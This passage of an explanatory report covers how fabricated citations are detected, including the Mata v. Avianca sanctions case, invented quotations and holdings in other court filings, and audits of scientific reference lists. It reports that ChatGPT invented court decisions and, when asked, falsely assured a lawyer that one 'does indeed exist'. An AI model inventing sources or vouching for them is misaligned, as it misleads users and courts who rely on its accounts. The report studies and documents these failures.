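The absence of visible errors is only weak evidence that a text is genuine. The ratio for a clean result is the share of invented items that pass the check divided by the share of genuine items that pass. In the worked example this is 40/99, or about 0.4, which lowers the probability of invention from 2 percent to 0.8 percent. If the check catches only 15 percent of inventions, a clean result lowers it only to 1.7 percent. A clean result is even less informative if authors have already run the check and corrected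 whatever it flagged, because the inventions that remain are the ones it misses.

A clean result is stronger evidence when the check rarely misses a problem. RefChecker passed one of the 33 problematic references and 35 of the 71 sound ones, so a pass cuts the odds that a reference is problematic by a factor of about 16, while a flag only roughly doubles them.

### Several errors with one cause

Two errors are more convincing than one, and it is tempting to multiply their ratios. This works only if one error does not make the other more likely, both among invented items and among genuine ones. In general,

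$$\text{combined ratio} = \text{ratio for error 1} \times \frac{P(\text{error 2} \mid \text{error 1, fabricated})}{P(\text{error 2} \mid \text{error 1, genuine})}$$

Suppose a wrong year and a wrong volume number each have a ratio of 10, which multiply to 100. But many journals start a new volume each year, so a reference manager that mixes up two versions of an article will often get both wrong. Suppose half of the genuine references with a wrong year also have a wrong volume, compared with 60 percent of the invented ones. The second error then multiplies the ratio by only 1.2, for a total of 12. At a base rate of 2 percent, the probability of invention is 20 percent, but treating the errors as independent would have given 67 percent. The Forensic Science Regulator calls this mistake "double-counting".

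The same problem arises when several programs flag the same reference. Four of the five programs that Badalova and Mayr tested search Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. If a real paper is missing from all three databases, all four may flag it, so their agreement is little better evidence of fabrication than a single flag.

One error can also spread to many papers. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for a paper on a method called AugMix in 16 papers at three AI conferences. They traced it to OpenReview, a site that hosts conference papers, where a "cite" button returned the wrong title. The 16 wrong citations may therefore be the result of a single software fault rather than 16 independent signs of fabrication.

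Dependence between errors can also make the evidence stronger. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites Ansari's finding that the invented citations in papers at NeurIPS 2025, a large AI conference, all had errors in several fields. The reference with the impossible page 974 fits this pattern, with a real title but four wrong authors. A typing error could explain the page, but it is hard to think of a single slip that would also replace every author. If errors cluster in invented references and no innocent cause links them in genuine ones, multiplying the separate ratios understates the evidence.

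### Wrong detail, invented item or machine author

An error might support the conclusion that a detail is wrong, that the whole item is invented, or that a machine wrote it. Forensic scientists similarly separate the question of whether a glass fragment came from a certain window from the question of whether the suspect broke that window. A very high likelihood ratio for the first question can mislead a court about the second.

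One reliable record is enough to show that a detail is wrong, but the error often proves nothing else. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that compared claims in medical texts with the sources cited for them. About 17 percent of the claims were inaccurate in some way, and the rate has not changed noticeably since the 1980s. A citation that does not support its claim is therefore poor evidence that a language model wrote the text.

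To show that an item is invented, a checker has to look for the item itself. One reference in the study by Denny and colleagues credits "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be" to three prominent researchers who did not write it. The paper exists and the DOI is correct. A model probably produced this reference, but it did not invent the paper. Of the 30 references with verified inventions, 17 mixed correct and invented details in this way.

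To judge whether an error suggests that a machine wrote something, we need to know how often people made such errors without one. Xu and colleagues found invalid citations in 0.76 to 0.98 percent of papers each year from 2020 to 2024, including the years before ChatGPT. They declined to attribute any single case to AI. Badalova and Mayr mention other possible sources of fabricated citations, including deliberate manipulation and paper mills (businesses that sell fake research papers).

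Zhao and colleagues treat the rate of unmatched references from before language models as ordinary error and attribute only the excess to models. For example, if 0.5 percent of references had no match before and 0.8 percent have none now, models probably account for three of every eight unmatched references. This method estimates how many unmatched references come from models, but it can't identify which ones.

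Some patterns point to a machine much more clearly, such as a real title with a full set of wrong authors. Denny and colleagues examined papers published since 2021, and all 30 of their verified cases appeared in 2025 or 2026. If ordinary carelessness often caused this error, some earlier papers should have contained it too. The error is therefore good evidence against a human slip, though a person could still have made up the details on purpose.

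Even if a model certainly wrote one of a paper's references, that does not show that it wrote the rest of the paper. Zhao and colleagues found that the increase in unmatched references came mostly from papers where no more than a tenth of the references were unmatched. Many of these papers' authors may have written the text themselves and asked a model only for a few more sources.

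## Invented court decisions and the details that exposed them

Most invented references are a single line long, but in *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers filed what looked like the text of six court decisions, all of which ChatGPT had written. Judge P. Kevin Castel examined three of them closely in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* of June 2023, which is still the best public record of what such texts get wrong.

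Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca because a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca answered that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international flights that sets a two-year limit. Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz, who normally worked in state courts, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit. He asked ChatGPT for federal cases that accepted this argument, and it produced some. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading any of the decisions it cited, and filed it on 1 March 2023.

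### The search came first

The inventions were discovered by searching for the cases, not by noticing a wrong detail. Two weeks after the filing, Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find most of the cases, and the few they found did not support Mata's argument. Castel also searched, could not find several of the cases, and ordered LoDuca to file copies. LoDuca filed excerpts that came from ChatGPT. The clerk of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, then confirmed that the lead case, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", was not a decision of that court. Nobody called Varghese had been a party there since its electronic records began in 2010.

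The brief cited "Varghese" as 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019), which means a 2019 Eleventh Circuit decision at page 1339 of volume 925 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series. That page belongs to a different decision, which starts on page 1291. Schwartz thought he might have failed to find the case because it was unpublished, had been appealed, or was difficult to access. None of these explanations fits the citation. An unpublished case, for example, would not be in the *Federal Reporter*, which is a printed series of published appeals court decisions.

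Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether "Varghese" was a real case. It answered that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. By then he had looked for the full decision himself and not found it. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, largely because they had stood by the cases after several warnings.

### What was wrong with the texts

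A careful reader can see some of the errors in the decisions themselves. "Varghese" starts as Susan Varghese's claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then becomes a complaint by Anish Varghese, who missed a flight from Bangkok because the airline had overbooked it. Anish files for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a debtor's assets are sold, but the text later refers to his Chapter 13 case, in which a debtor repays over several years. A real decision would mention a switch between the two, which debtors sometimes make. The text also stops without a conclusion.

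"Petersen v. Iran Air" cites itself, with volume and page number, to support its legal conclusion. This is a clear anachronism, since a decision normally gets its page number only after the judge has finished writing it.

Other errors take some legal knowledge to spot. "Petersen" supposedly comes from the federal court in the District of Columbia, but it discusses "the state courts of Washington", as if the capital were in Washington State. "Miller v. United Airlines" applies the Warsaw Convention, a treaty on international flights, to a crash on a domestic flight from Denver to Colorado Springs. "Varghese" lists Patrick Higginbotham among its three Eleventh Circuit judges, but he sits on the Fifth Circuit.

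The wrong judge is probably the best-known error in the case, but it could not prove by itself that the decision was fabricated. American appeals courts borrow judges from one another, though a genuine decision normally marks the visitor as "sitting by designation", so Higginbotham's name was a good reason to look the case up. Schwartz, who had been in practice for about 30 years, did not notice the error. He later said the decisions had seemed reliable partly because they gave "the names of the judges from the correct locations".

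Finding the remaining errors required checking outside records. In "Miller", United Airlines files for bankruptcy on 4 December 1992. Castel found no public record of a United bankruptcy around that time, and the airline did file in 2002. The invented date is ten years too early, but it fits the rest of the story, in which the crash happens in 1991 and the court rules in 1999. The correct date would have put the bankruptcy three years after the decision that describes it. All three texts also include docket numbers, the serial numbers courts assign to cases, and each number belongs to a different case.

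Castel wrote that he did not need to list every deficiency, and his list omits at least two anachronisms. "Miller", dated 1999, names Barrington Parker of the Second Circuit as its author, but Parker joined that court in 2001. "Varghese" quotes a real Supreme Court case, *El Al v. Tseng*, on the purpose of the Montreal Convention, but the Court decided *Tseng* in January 1999, and the convention dates from May of that year.

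### Why the parts do not fit together

Castel recorded what actually appears at the volume and page given for nine decisions that did not exist as cited, including several cited inside "Varghese".

| Invented decision | Court and year in the citation | Court and year of what is really there |
|---|---|---|
| Varghese | Eleventh Circuit, 2019 | D.C. Circuit, 2019 |
| Miller | Second Circuit, 1999 | Third Circuit, 1999 |
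| Petersen | District of Columbia, 2012 | District of Columbia, 2012 |
| Holliday | Eleventh Circuit, 1984 | Eleventh Circuit, 1984 |
| General Wire Spring | Fifth Circuit, 1977 | Fourth Circuit, 1977 |
| Hyatt | Eleventh Circuit, 1996 | Eleventh Circuit, no year given |
| Zaunbrecher | Eleventh Circuit, 2014 | Eleventh Circuit, 2014 |
| Zicherman | Eleventh Circuit, 2008 | Eleventh Circuit, 2008 |
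| BDC 56 | New Hampshire bankruptcy court, 2005 | New York bankruptcy court, 2005 |

The year is right in all eight rows where Castel gives one, and the court is right in five of nine. Publishers print these volumes in order, so every citation to volume 516 of the *Federal Reporter*'s third series gives the year 2008. That pairing appears many times in a model's training data. Much less text records which case is on page 1237 of the volume, and the model produced a page number that was only plausible.

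The docket numbers follow the same pattern. "Varghese", supposedly decided in 2019, carries the Eleventh Circuit number 18-13694. The first two digits give the year of filing, and 2018 is plausible for a 2019 decision, but the full number belongs to a different case.

Two of the names in the table belong to real cases, but their invented citations have the right volume number and the wrong series of books. *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* is a Supreme Court decision in volume 516 of the *United States Reports*, and the invented version is cited to volume 516 of the *Federal Reporter*. *In re BDC 56* is in volume 330 of the *Federal Reporter*, and the invented version is cited to volume 330 of the *Bankruptcy Reporter*.

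The invented citations had no real records behind them, so they followed the patterns shared by thousands of real citations but got wrong the details that depend on a particular record. This might also explain the Higginbotham error. The Eleventh Circuit split from the Fifth in 1981 and still cites the Fifth's older decisions, so judges from the two courts probably appear together in a lot of legal writing. This explanation is inferred from the output, since nobody examined the inside of the model. It also doesn't explain why George became Anish. The name George was already in the text, so the model seems simply to have failed to keep it consistent.

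### Slips in the genuine documents

Real papers from the same lawsuit contain similar errors. LoDuca's affidavit answered orders from 11 and 12 April 2023, but the notary recorded that he swore to it on 25 January. In a footnote to his *Order to Show Cause* (2023), Castel called this an anomaly and told LoDuca to bring the signed original to the hearing. Castel's own order of 11 April set a deadline of 18 April 2022, almost a year earlier. It also spelled "Petersen" as "Peterson", and his May order called the airline "China South". His two longer orders give different names for the real case at the "Varghese" citation, *A.D. v. Azar* in one and *J.D. v. Azar* in the other.

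These slips are isolated, unlike the errors in the invented decisions. A wrong year or letter has an obvious cause, and the rest of the document still agrees with the court's files. The docket number, printed reporter page and Lexis number given for "Petersen" lead to three different real cases, one of them in Michigan, which no single typing error would explain.

### How the databases label false authorities

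Castel attached the full text of "Varghese" to his order as a warning, marked as not to be cited. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis both imported the appendix as ordinary text and added links to the cases cited in it, some of which led to other fake cases. Within days, both companies had replaced the text with an image.

Westlaw and Lexis now put a notice above any decision that discusses invented citations. Westlaw's notice calls the citations unverified and "likely generated by AI tools", and says they do not come from the court. Lexis's new notice, which it was introducing in June 2026, calls them unverifiable and possibly invalid, without mentioning AI. Lexis's wording is more careful, because a citation can be false whether a person or an AI made it up. On 5 June 2026, Lexis had 889 decisions with its older notice and Westlaw had 797 with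 its own. Both services have occasionally linked an invented case to the real one that shares its citation.

Lexis also plans to tell readers what is false about each citation. It distinguishes four possibilities:

- a fictional citation
- a fictional case name attached to a real but unrelated citation
- a fictional quotation attributed to a real case
- a fictional holding attributed to a real case (the holding is the legal point that the court decided)

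The name "Varghese" is invented, and the cited page belongs to another decision. Printed reporters are complete records, so a fictional citation or a mismatched name contains an impossible detail that a quick lookup exposes. The nonprofit Free Law Project runs a free tool that checks citations against more than 18 million real ones. But Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that the tool shows only that a case exists. Someone still has to read the case to see whether it supports the point.

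### Invented quotations

The Southern District of Florida's *Order* (2025) in a group of lawsuits by the company ByoPlanet opens with a sentence about candor and honesty in court, credited to Justice Antonin Scalia's concurrence in the 1994 Supreme Court case *Liteky v. United States*. Judge David Leibowitz then says that the sentence is absolutely correct but that Scalia never wrote it. Leibowitz got it by asking ChatGPT for "scalia quotes on candor".

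The citation's only error is the word "concurring", which a specialist could catch because Scalia wrote the opinion of the Court in *Liteky*. The case, the year and the justice are real, and Scalia might well have held the view. Without that error, a reader would have to search the text of the opinion to discover that the quotation isn't there.

The lawyer in the ByoPlanet cases had filed many quotations like this. He quoted a real appeals decision, *Hood v. Tompkins*, as holding that "Rule 11 sanctions require bad faith, not clerical error". *Hood* does not contain that sentence or discuss clerical errors or bad faith. When the court ordered him to explain his false citations, his response contained two more invented quotations from real cases.

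The response also contained a quotation that was slightly wrong. He wrote "the key to unlocking a court's inherent power" where the decision has "that inherent power", and he cited the page before the correct one. Leibowitz declined to conclude that AI had produced this misquotation and did not punish him for it. That seems right, since people often make this mistake when they quote from memory or notes. How much a quotation differs from its nearest real match is therefore better evidence of fabrication than whether it differs at all.

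Some invented quotations have no near match in any real decision. In a dispute with the company Archblock, Daniel An attributed the sentence "A party cannot unilaterally decide to stay discovery" to a real case. The judge in the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) could not find it in that case or in any other, in Delaware or elsewhere. The sentence is short and sounds like law, so its wording gives a reader no reason to doubt it.

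### Invented holdings

A false holding is even harder to catch, because there are no exact words to search for. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), a Delaware dispute over legal fees, Vice Chancellor Lori Will describes a brief full of invented citations, quotations and legal propositions. The day after the other side pointed them out, the lawyer filed a corrected version in which he had removed the quotation marks around the false statements but kept the statements themselves.

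The corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that company fiduciaries almost always have a financial stake aligned with the company's. *Perconti* is a real case about someone who used corporate funds for personal benefit, but it does not contain that idea. Because the brief did not put the idea in quotation marks, a quick text search could not refute the claim. A checker has to read the case and judge whether it supports the idea, and lawyers can disagree about that. The lawyer insisted that his authorities were real and supported his arguments.

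The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation check to a junior attorney and a paralegal, according to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026). In November 2026 the court ordered him to pay $2,500.

Standard legal software doesn't help much when a real case is cited for a false proposition. *KeyCite*, a Westlaw service, tracks how later courts have treated a decision, so such a case passes its check, as Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* notes. A quick skim may even confirm that the case concerns a related area of law.

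False holdings, like inaccurate citations in medical papers, are poor evidence that a machine was involved, since lawyers overstated what precedents held long before 2022. A careless lawyer can easily misread a real case, but carelessness alone is unlikely to produce an invented case with a citation to a printed reporter.

These less visible errors may be a growing share of the problem. In February 2026, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit wrote that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Tools that search real databases while they write still make such errors, and a later section covers how often.

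### What courts now require

American courts have no uniform rule on AI, but the basic duty predates the technology. Under Rule 11 of the federal rules, and similar state rules, anyone who signs a filing certifies after reasonable inquiry that its legal claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. Castel held that a fake opinion is not existing law. Will added that lawyers cannot delegate the duty to check, whether to a paralegal or a program.

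In 2023 the Texas judge Brantley Starr required that filings either contain no AI text or be checked by a human against "print reporters or traditional legal databases", according to the Washington Examiner's *Lawyers embrace AI tools amid lack of uniform rules in courts*. In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court changed its rules so that filers must verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". This wording covers both invented cases and real cases with false quotations.

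Some courts impose extra duties only on people who have already filed false citations. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Requiring Certification on Use of Generative AI* applied to only one person, An. The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for every lawyer in the circuit but decided against it, according to the legal data company Vaquill. In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit, which covers western states, imposed a two-year certification requirement on one firm and suspended the firm's two lawyers from practicing before it for six months. The court also told lawyers who discover an error to alert the court and the other side immediately and to disclose where the error came from.

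These rules require someone to look up the source, but judges don't have to recognize machine-generated text. Avianca's lawyers also found the problem in 2023 by looking up sources.

### The cases that nobody caught

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, started a public database of these decisions in April 2025. It had 2,184 entries on 12 October 2026 and 2,334 by late November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). About two thirds of the October entries came from the United States, where court records are easier to search. People without a lawyer accounted for 885 of the U.S. entries and lawyers for 587.

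Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* normally lists a decision only if the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, but it also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged and not confirmed. Charlotin codes each false item as fabricated, falsely quoted or misrepresented, and records whether it is case law or something else, such as an exhibit. For *Mata*, he records ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases.

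Courts often inferred that AI was involved. Vaquill counted the American entries that involve a lawyer and found the tool listed as "implied" in 321 of 587 and "unidentified" in another 145. The inference is usually reasonable but not always justified. In December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal, *State v. Smith*. The lawyer admitted that the cases did not exist but denied using generative AI for that part of the brief, and the court did not determine where they came from. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) reports that a different tracker, run by the company Axis Intelligence, still listed the case as an AI incident.

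The larger problem is selection, because Charlotin records only fabrications that someone caught and a court then wrote about. He says the full number of fake citations must be larger. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from the legal software company Clio, divides an earlier count of about 955 American cases by 40 million lawsuits and gets one documented hallucination per 41,000 lawsuits. This rate includes only detected fabrications, so the actual rate could be much higher.

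Judges can also miss invented cases. Belanger (2025), in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, describes a Georgia court order that relied on apparently fake cases. The error came out only when an appeals panel vacated the order, which would presumably have stood if the losing side had not appealed.

Selection also distorts the recorded mix of errors. Social Science Space analyzed the entries up to December 2025 and found that fabricated citations were the most common type, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations. Fabricated citations are also the easiest to catch. Suppose filings in one year contain 1,000 invented cases and 1,000 false holdings, and opponents and judges catch 80 percent of the invented cases but only 20 percent of the false holdings. The records will then contain 800 invented cases and 200 false holdings.

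The trend is just as hard to interpret. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he largely attributes the decline to better models and tools. He may be right, but suppose that in the second year of the example, invented cases fall by half to 500 while false holdings double to 2,000. At the same detection rates, courts would record 400 of each, so the recorded total would drop from 1,000 to 800 while the real total rose from 2,000 to 2,500.

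For the same reason, the database cannot show what share of invented authorities contain a wrong judge, an impossible date or another visible error. Inventions with such errors are more likely to be included, and the database has no sample of genuine citations for comparison. To measure how reliably these errors signal invention, someone would have to check a random sample of court filings, including those nobody challenged.

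## Impossible references and how well they are detected

Researchers have checked millions of scientific references, including many that no reader had questioned, but nobody has checked a random sample of court filings. Scientific references are easier to check than most texts because they usually include identifiers, such as a book's ISBN or an article's DOI. Some identifiers follow such strict rules that a reader can rule out a false one by hand.

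### Checks that need no library

An ISBN, the 13-digit number on the back of a book, ends in a check digit that depends on the other twelve. To test a number, multiply the first twelve digits alternately by 1 and 3 and add the results. The check digit must bring the total up to a multiple of 10. Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing gives the example of a textbook on electric circuits that ChatGPT cited with the ISBN 9780470521571:

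$$9 + 21 + 8 + 0 + 4 + 21 + 0 + 15 + 2 + 3 + 5 + 21 = 109$$

The next multiple of 10 is 110, so the last digit must be 1, and it is. The number is valid, but the citation isn't much use because ChatGPT gave no page number.

If a model invents all 13 digits of an ISBN, the check digit will be right by chance about one time in ten. If it uses the real ISBN of another book, the number always passes the test. A number with a single mistyped digit always fails, as do most numbers with two neighboring digits swapped. A failed test therefore proves that the number is wrong, but the cause may be a typing error.

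Another example on the same page is a draft article that listed a self-published art book under the number 979-8-987654321-0. The number has 14 digits, so it cannot be an ISBN, and nine of them count down from 9 to 1. The book may still exist, with a placeholder instead of its real ISBN.

arXiv, the main preprint site for physics, mathematics and computer science, numbers its papers by date. The first two digits of an identifier give the year and the next two give the month, so an identifier that begins with 2512 belongs to a paper from December 2025. If a reference says that this preprint came out in 2023, either the date or the identifier must be wrong. An identifier that begins with 2513 cannot exist at all.

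This works only for the date of the preprint itself. A paper posted in December 2025 may appear in a journal in 2026, and authors sometimes upload an article years after a journal published it. Papers submitted in the last days of a month can also get the next month's number, so a one-month gap doesn't show that a reference is fabricated.

Other impossible details take a quick lookup to detect. ChatGPT once cited an article on Ohm's law by C. L. Fortescue in the November 1967 issue of *Proceedings of the IEEE*, but Fortescue had died more than 30 years earlier. Journals occasionally print work after an author's death, so the issue's table of contents, which lists nothing similar, is better evidence. The citation's DOI contains "PROC" and "1967", which fit the claimed journal and date, but it belongs to a different article. The invented citations in *Mata* also led to different documents.

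An absurd identifier can also have an innocent cause. From 2018 to 2023, a design fault in Wikipedia's editing software led many editors to insert references to medical articles with very low PubMed numbers. For example, a list of Disney television films cited article number 9, which is about rat livers. In December 2023, an article on aids for people with brain injuries cited PubMed article number 3, an irrelevant chemistry paper. Here an AI tool was the likely cause, since the paper was the third source in its list. A reader needs the edit history to tell the two kinds of error apart.

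### An invented reference with almost nothing wrong

Naddaf and Quill (2026), in the *Nature* feature *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, examine one reference that an AI model generated for a 2025 study. It cites a nonexistent article, "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions", by J. L. Schleider, M. R. Abel and J. R. Weisz, in volume 18 of the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology* (2022), pages 351–378.

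Almost every part of the reference is plausible. Schleider has published on single-session interventions for teenagers, and the other two have written papers with Schleider. The title shares some words with the titles of their real papers. Volume 18 is plausible for 2022, and the page range is plausible for that volume. The DOI starts like the journal's real DOIs but does not resolve.

An expert in the field might find a fabricated reference that mixes real fragments more convincing than an outsider would, because the expert knows that the listed authors work on the subject together. Joe Shockman of Grounded AI, which sells a reference checker, calls these mixtures "Frankenstein" citations.

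The broken DOI is a good reason to look further but weak evidence that the reference was invented, because models often get the DOIs of real papers wrong. In one experiment that Naddaf and Quill describe, OpenAI's GPT-4o invented nearly 20 percent of 176 references, and 45 percent of the rest contained errors, often in the DOI. Checking the volume's table of contents would settle the Schleider case.

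### Wikipedia's deletion rule

Wikipedia has turned some of these checks into a rule. Editors normally discuss a proposed deletion for seven days. Under a policy the English edition adopted in August 2025, an administrator can delete an article of unreviewed machine text more quickly if it meets certain criteria, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles*.

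According to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*, Wikipedia can rapidly delete an article if the text contains a chatbot's words to its user, such as "Here is your article about…", or if its sources are obviously false. False sources include books and studies that don't exist and links to pages on an entirely different subject.

A citation would also be obviously false if its source were older than the event it is cited for. A newspaper article from 2020 cannot report who won an election in 2022. But it can report that the election was planned, so an administrator would have to check which claim it is cited for.

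The rule covers only the most objective signs, so a high score from AI-detection software or a suspicious writing style does not qualify. The advice page suggests looking for several dead links in a new article, preferably ones that web archives never recorded, because any single link can break with age. It also warns that a real source may not support the text that cites it. One passage cited page 12 of Barry Goldwater's *The Conscience of a Conservative* for a point about the philosopher Edmund Burke, but a search of the book finds no mention of Burke.

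Since March 2026 the English Wikipedia has banned using language models to write or rewrite articles, apart from translation and light editing. The deletion rule is still useful because it doesn't require anyone to prove that a machine wrote the text. A few wrong deletions are also tolerable, since administrators can restore the pages.

### Audits of the scientific literature

Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. Their software looked up each title in an index built from two catalogs, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found 95.1 percent of them. A language model then repaired badly extracted titles and removed items that were not academic works, such as news articles. This left 1.54 percent of the references, about 1.7 million, which the researchers looked up in Google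 Scholar.

Most of those 1.7 million were probably real works. The unmatched share stayed fairly level until late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, then rose, most steeply from mid-2024. Zhao and colleagues subtract the old level as ordinary error, which leaves these estimates:

| Archive | Share of references attributed to models, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
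| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Assuming that the trends continued to December, they estimate 146,932 invented references in the four archives for 2025.

The subtraction assumes that ordinary errors would have stayed at their old level. That could be wrong if, for example, catalogs take months to add new works, which would leave some real, recent references unmatched. The Google Scholar search should reduce this problem. Evidence from arXiv also points to language models, since the subfields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing also have more unmatched references, with a correlation of 0.44.

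The estimate is more likely too low than too high. It covers only titles that don't exist, so it misses real titles with false authors. The researchers also accepted a title if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so an invented reference counts as real once several papers have copied it. Google Scholar contains a growing number of entries known only from other papers' reference lists, and the check gets weaker as false references spread.

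A second audit, published by Maxim Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet* (2026), found far fewer fabricated references. It identified 4,046 likely fakes among 97.1 million references in PubMed Central's open-access biomedical articles from January 2023 to February 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimated twice as many in PubMed Central for a single month.

The two audits counted different things. Badalova and Mayr explain that Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, and counted a reference as fabricated if its identifier belonged to a different work and its title appeared in no major database. This is strong evidence in each case, but it misses fabricated references that have no identifier, so their count is best read as a minimum.

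The trend they found is probably more reliable than their total, because they applied the same test throughout. One paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026.

Rates are higher in computer science. Naddaf and Quill cite an analysis of nearly 18,000 papers from three conferences, which found that the share with at least one suspect reference rose from about 0.3 percent in 2024 to 2.6 percent in 2025.

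### What gives invented references away

The most closely studied set of invented references comes from NeurIPS 2025. GPTZero, which sells AI-text detection software, scanned the 4,841 accepted papers and confirmed 100 invented citations in 53 of them. Each paper had passed three to five expert reviewers. The researcher Mohammad Samar Ansari later sorted the 100 citations by hand. He judged 66 to be complete fabrications and 27 to be real references with some false details. Four had a genuine identifier that led to an unrelated work, two contained placeholder text such as "John Doe and Jane Smith", and he put one in a separate category.

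Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, ran the same 100 citations through a checker that finds the closest real paper and compares the two. It scores the title, authors and journal from 0 to 100 and combines them:

$$\text{score} = 0.60 \times \text{title} + 0.25 \times \text{authors} + 0.15 \times \text{journal}$$

The checker labels a citation "verified" if it scores 80 or more and "likely hallucinated" if it scores below 60. It did not verify 94 of the 100.

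Author names were the main sign that a reference was fabricated. They scored 8 on average, compared with 62 for titles. Invented titles often closely resemble real ones, but the names listed with them rarely belong to the matching paper.

Despite this, the formula gives titles more than twice the weight of authors, which explains some of the six misses. If the software cannot read the authors or the journal, it uses the title score in their place. One invented citation had a title score of 100 and no readable authors or journal, so it scored 100 overall. Another had a title score of 100, an author score of 33.3 and no journal, so it scored 60 + 8.3 + 15, or 83.3, and also passed.

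Dates are probably not a good signal in these results, even though the cited year differed from the closest real paper's year in 70 cases and matched in only 12. When a citation is completely invented, the closest real paper is a different work, and two papers on the same subject usually appear in different years. The mismatch is therefore not an anachronism, because an invented work has no real publication year for the citation to contradict.

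Zhao and colleagues found that authors in invented references were 22 percent less likely than others to match any real researcher's profile. Those who did match had 69 percent more publications and 58 percent more citations than authors in comparable genuine references. Prominent researchers' names appear more often in training data, which might explain why models produce them. Invented references also list fewer authors and less often follow the custom in many sciences of putting a senior researcher last.

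These patterns are visible only across thousands of references. For example, male names are 7.6 percent more common among the authors in invented references. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.08, which is too small to help an editor judge a single citation.

False author names also don't mean that the cited work is invented. *CITEANCHOR* (Tong, Nie and Zhang, 2026) tried to trace 423 false citations from real manuscripts and records to their sources. It identified a single real work for 252 of them, and in 185 of those the only error was in the author list. Many writers use language models just to format their references, and a model may change names or identifiers in the process. The writer may still have read the paper and used it correctly.

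### How often a flag is right

Every program that flags references raises some false alarms. Naddaf and Quill measured how many in a joint project between *Nature*'s news team and Grounded AI. They sampled more than 4,000 publications from 2025, spread evenly across five large publishers. Grounded AI's program ranked the publications by how many serious reference errors they contained and how closely those errors resembled the ones AI models make. The program had learned to judge this resemblance from 20,000 papers that the company had two models write.

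The journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious publications by hand. In 65 of them, at least one reference pointed to a work that did not seem to exist. In 22, the references were real, but the program had often failed to recognize them because of the journal's formatting. The remaining 13 were unclear. Some cited regional journals in languages other than English, and others contained mismatches that looked like ordinary human mistakes. So even among the highest-ranked publications, between 22 and 35 percent were wrongly flagged.

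If 65 in 4,000 (about 1.6 percent) is typical, more than 110,000 of the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025 contain an invalid reference. The real number is likely higher, since the journalists checked only 100 publications and the program flagged a few hundred more as suspect. But models may not have caused all of these, because Xu and colleagues found invalid citations in nearly 1 percent of the papers they examined from before ChatGPT. Grounded AI's co-founder Nick Morley says the errors of 2025 differ in kind from the earlier ones, which supports attributing much of the total to AI.

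The largest screening so far took place at ICLR 2026, a major AI conference. GPTZero's program scanned more than 700,000 citations in the submissions and flagged 9,000 for a person to check. About 1,000 manuscripts contained at least one flagged citation. The organizers rejected every manuscript in which they confirmed an invented reference, but would not tell *Nature* exactly how many they had rejected.

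Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, used the conference's public list of rejections to collect 807 fabricated citations from 647 submissions that the organizers had rejected without review. If the 647 rejections and the count of flagged manuscripts come from the same screening, about two thirds of the flagged manuscripts contained a confirmed fabricated citation, close to the share in *Nature*'s sample. The same proportion can't be calculated for individual citations, because the organizers may have stopped checking a paper after the first confirmed case.

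It is less clear how many invented references journals catch. Shockman says that his company's program flags about ten times as many in submissions as in published papers, and concludes that publishers stop a large share. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and found that 85.3 percent of the invented references were still there. Their study followed only accepted papers, so both findings could be true if journals reject many of the worst manuscripts but seldom correct the reference lists of those they accept.

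### Why test results do not carry over to real papers

CiteTracer, a program by Li and colleagues, has some of the best published results. It splits a reference into fields such as title, authors and year, then searches databases and the web until it finds a record to compare. Besides "real" and "hallucinated", it has a third verdict, "potential", for cases that the evidence can't settle, such as a nickname in place of a first name or a page number that no database records.

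The researchers tested the detector on 2,450 references, most of which they made by altering genuine ones in a controlled way. It correctly identified the exact type of error, or the absence of one, in 97.1 percent of them. In a separate set of 957 fabricated citations from submissions rejected by two conferences, it labeled 929 (also 97.1 percent) as hallucinated and the other 28 as "potential".

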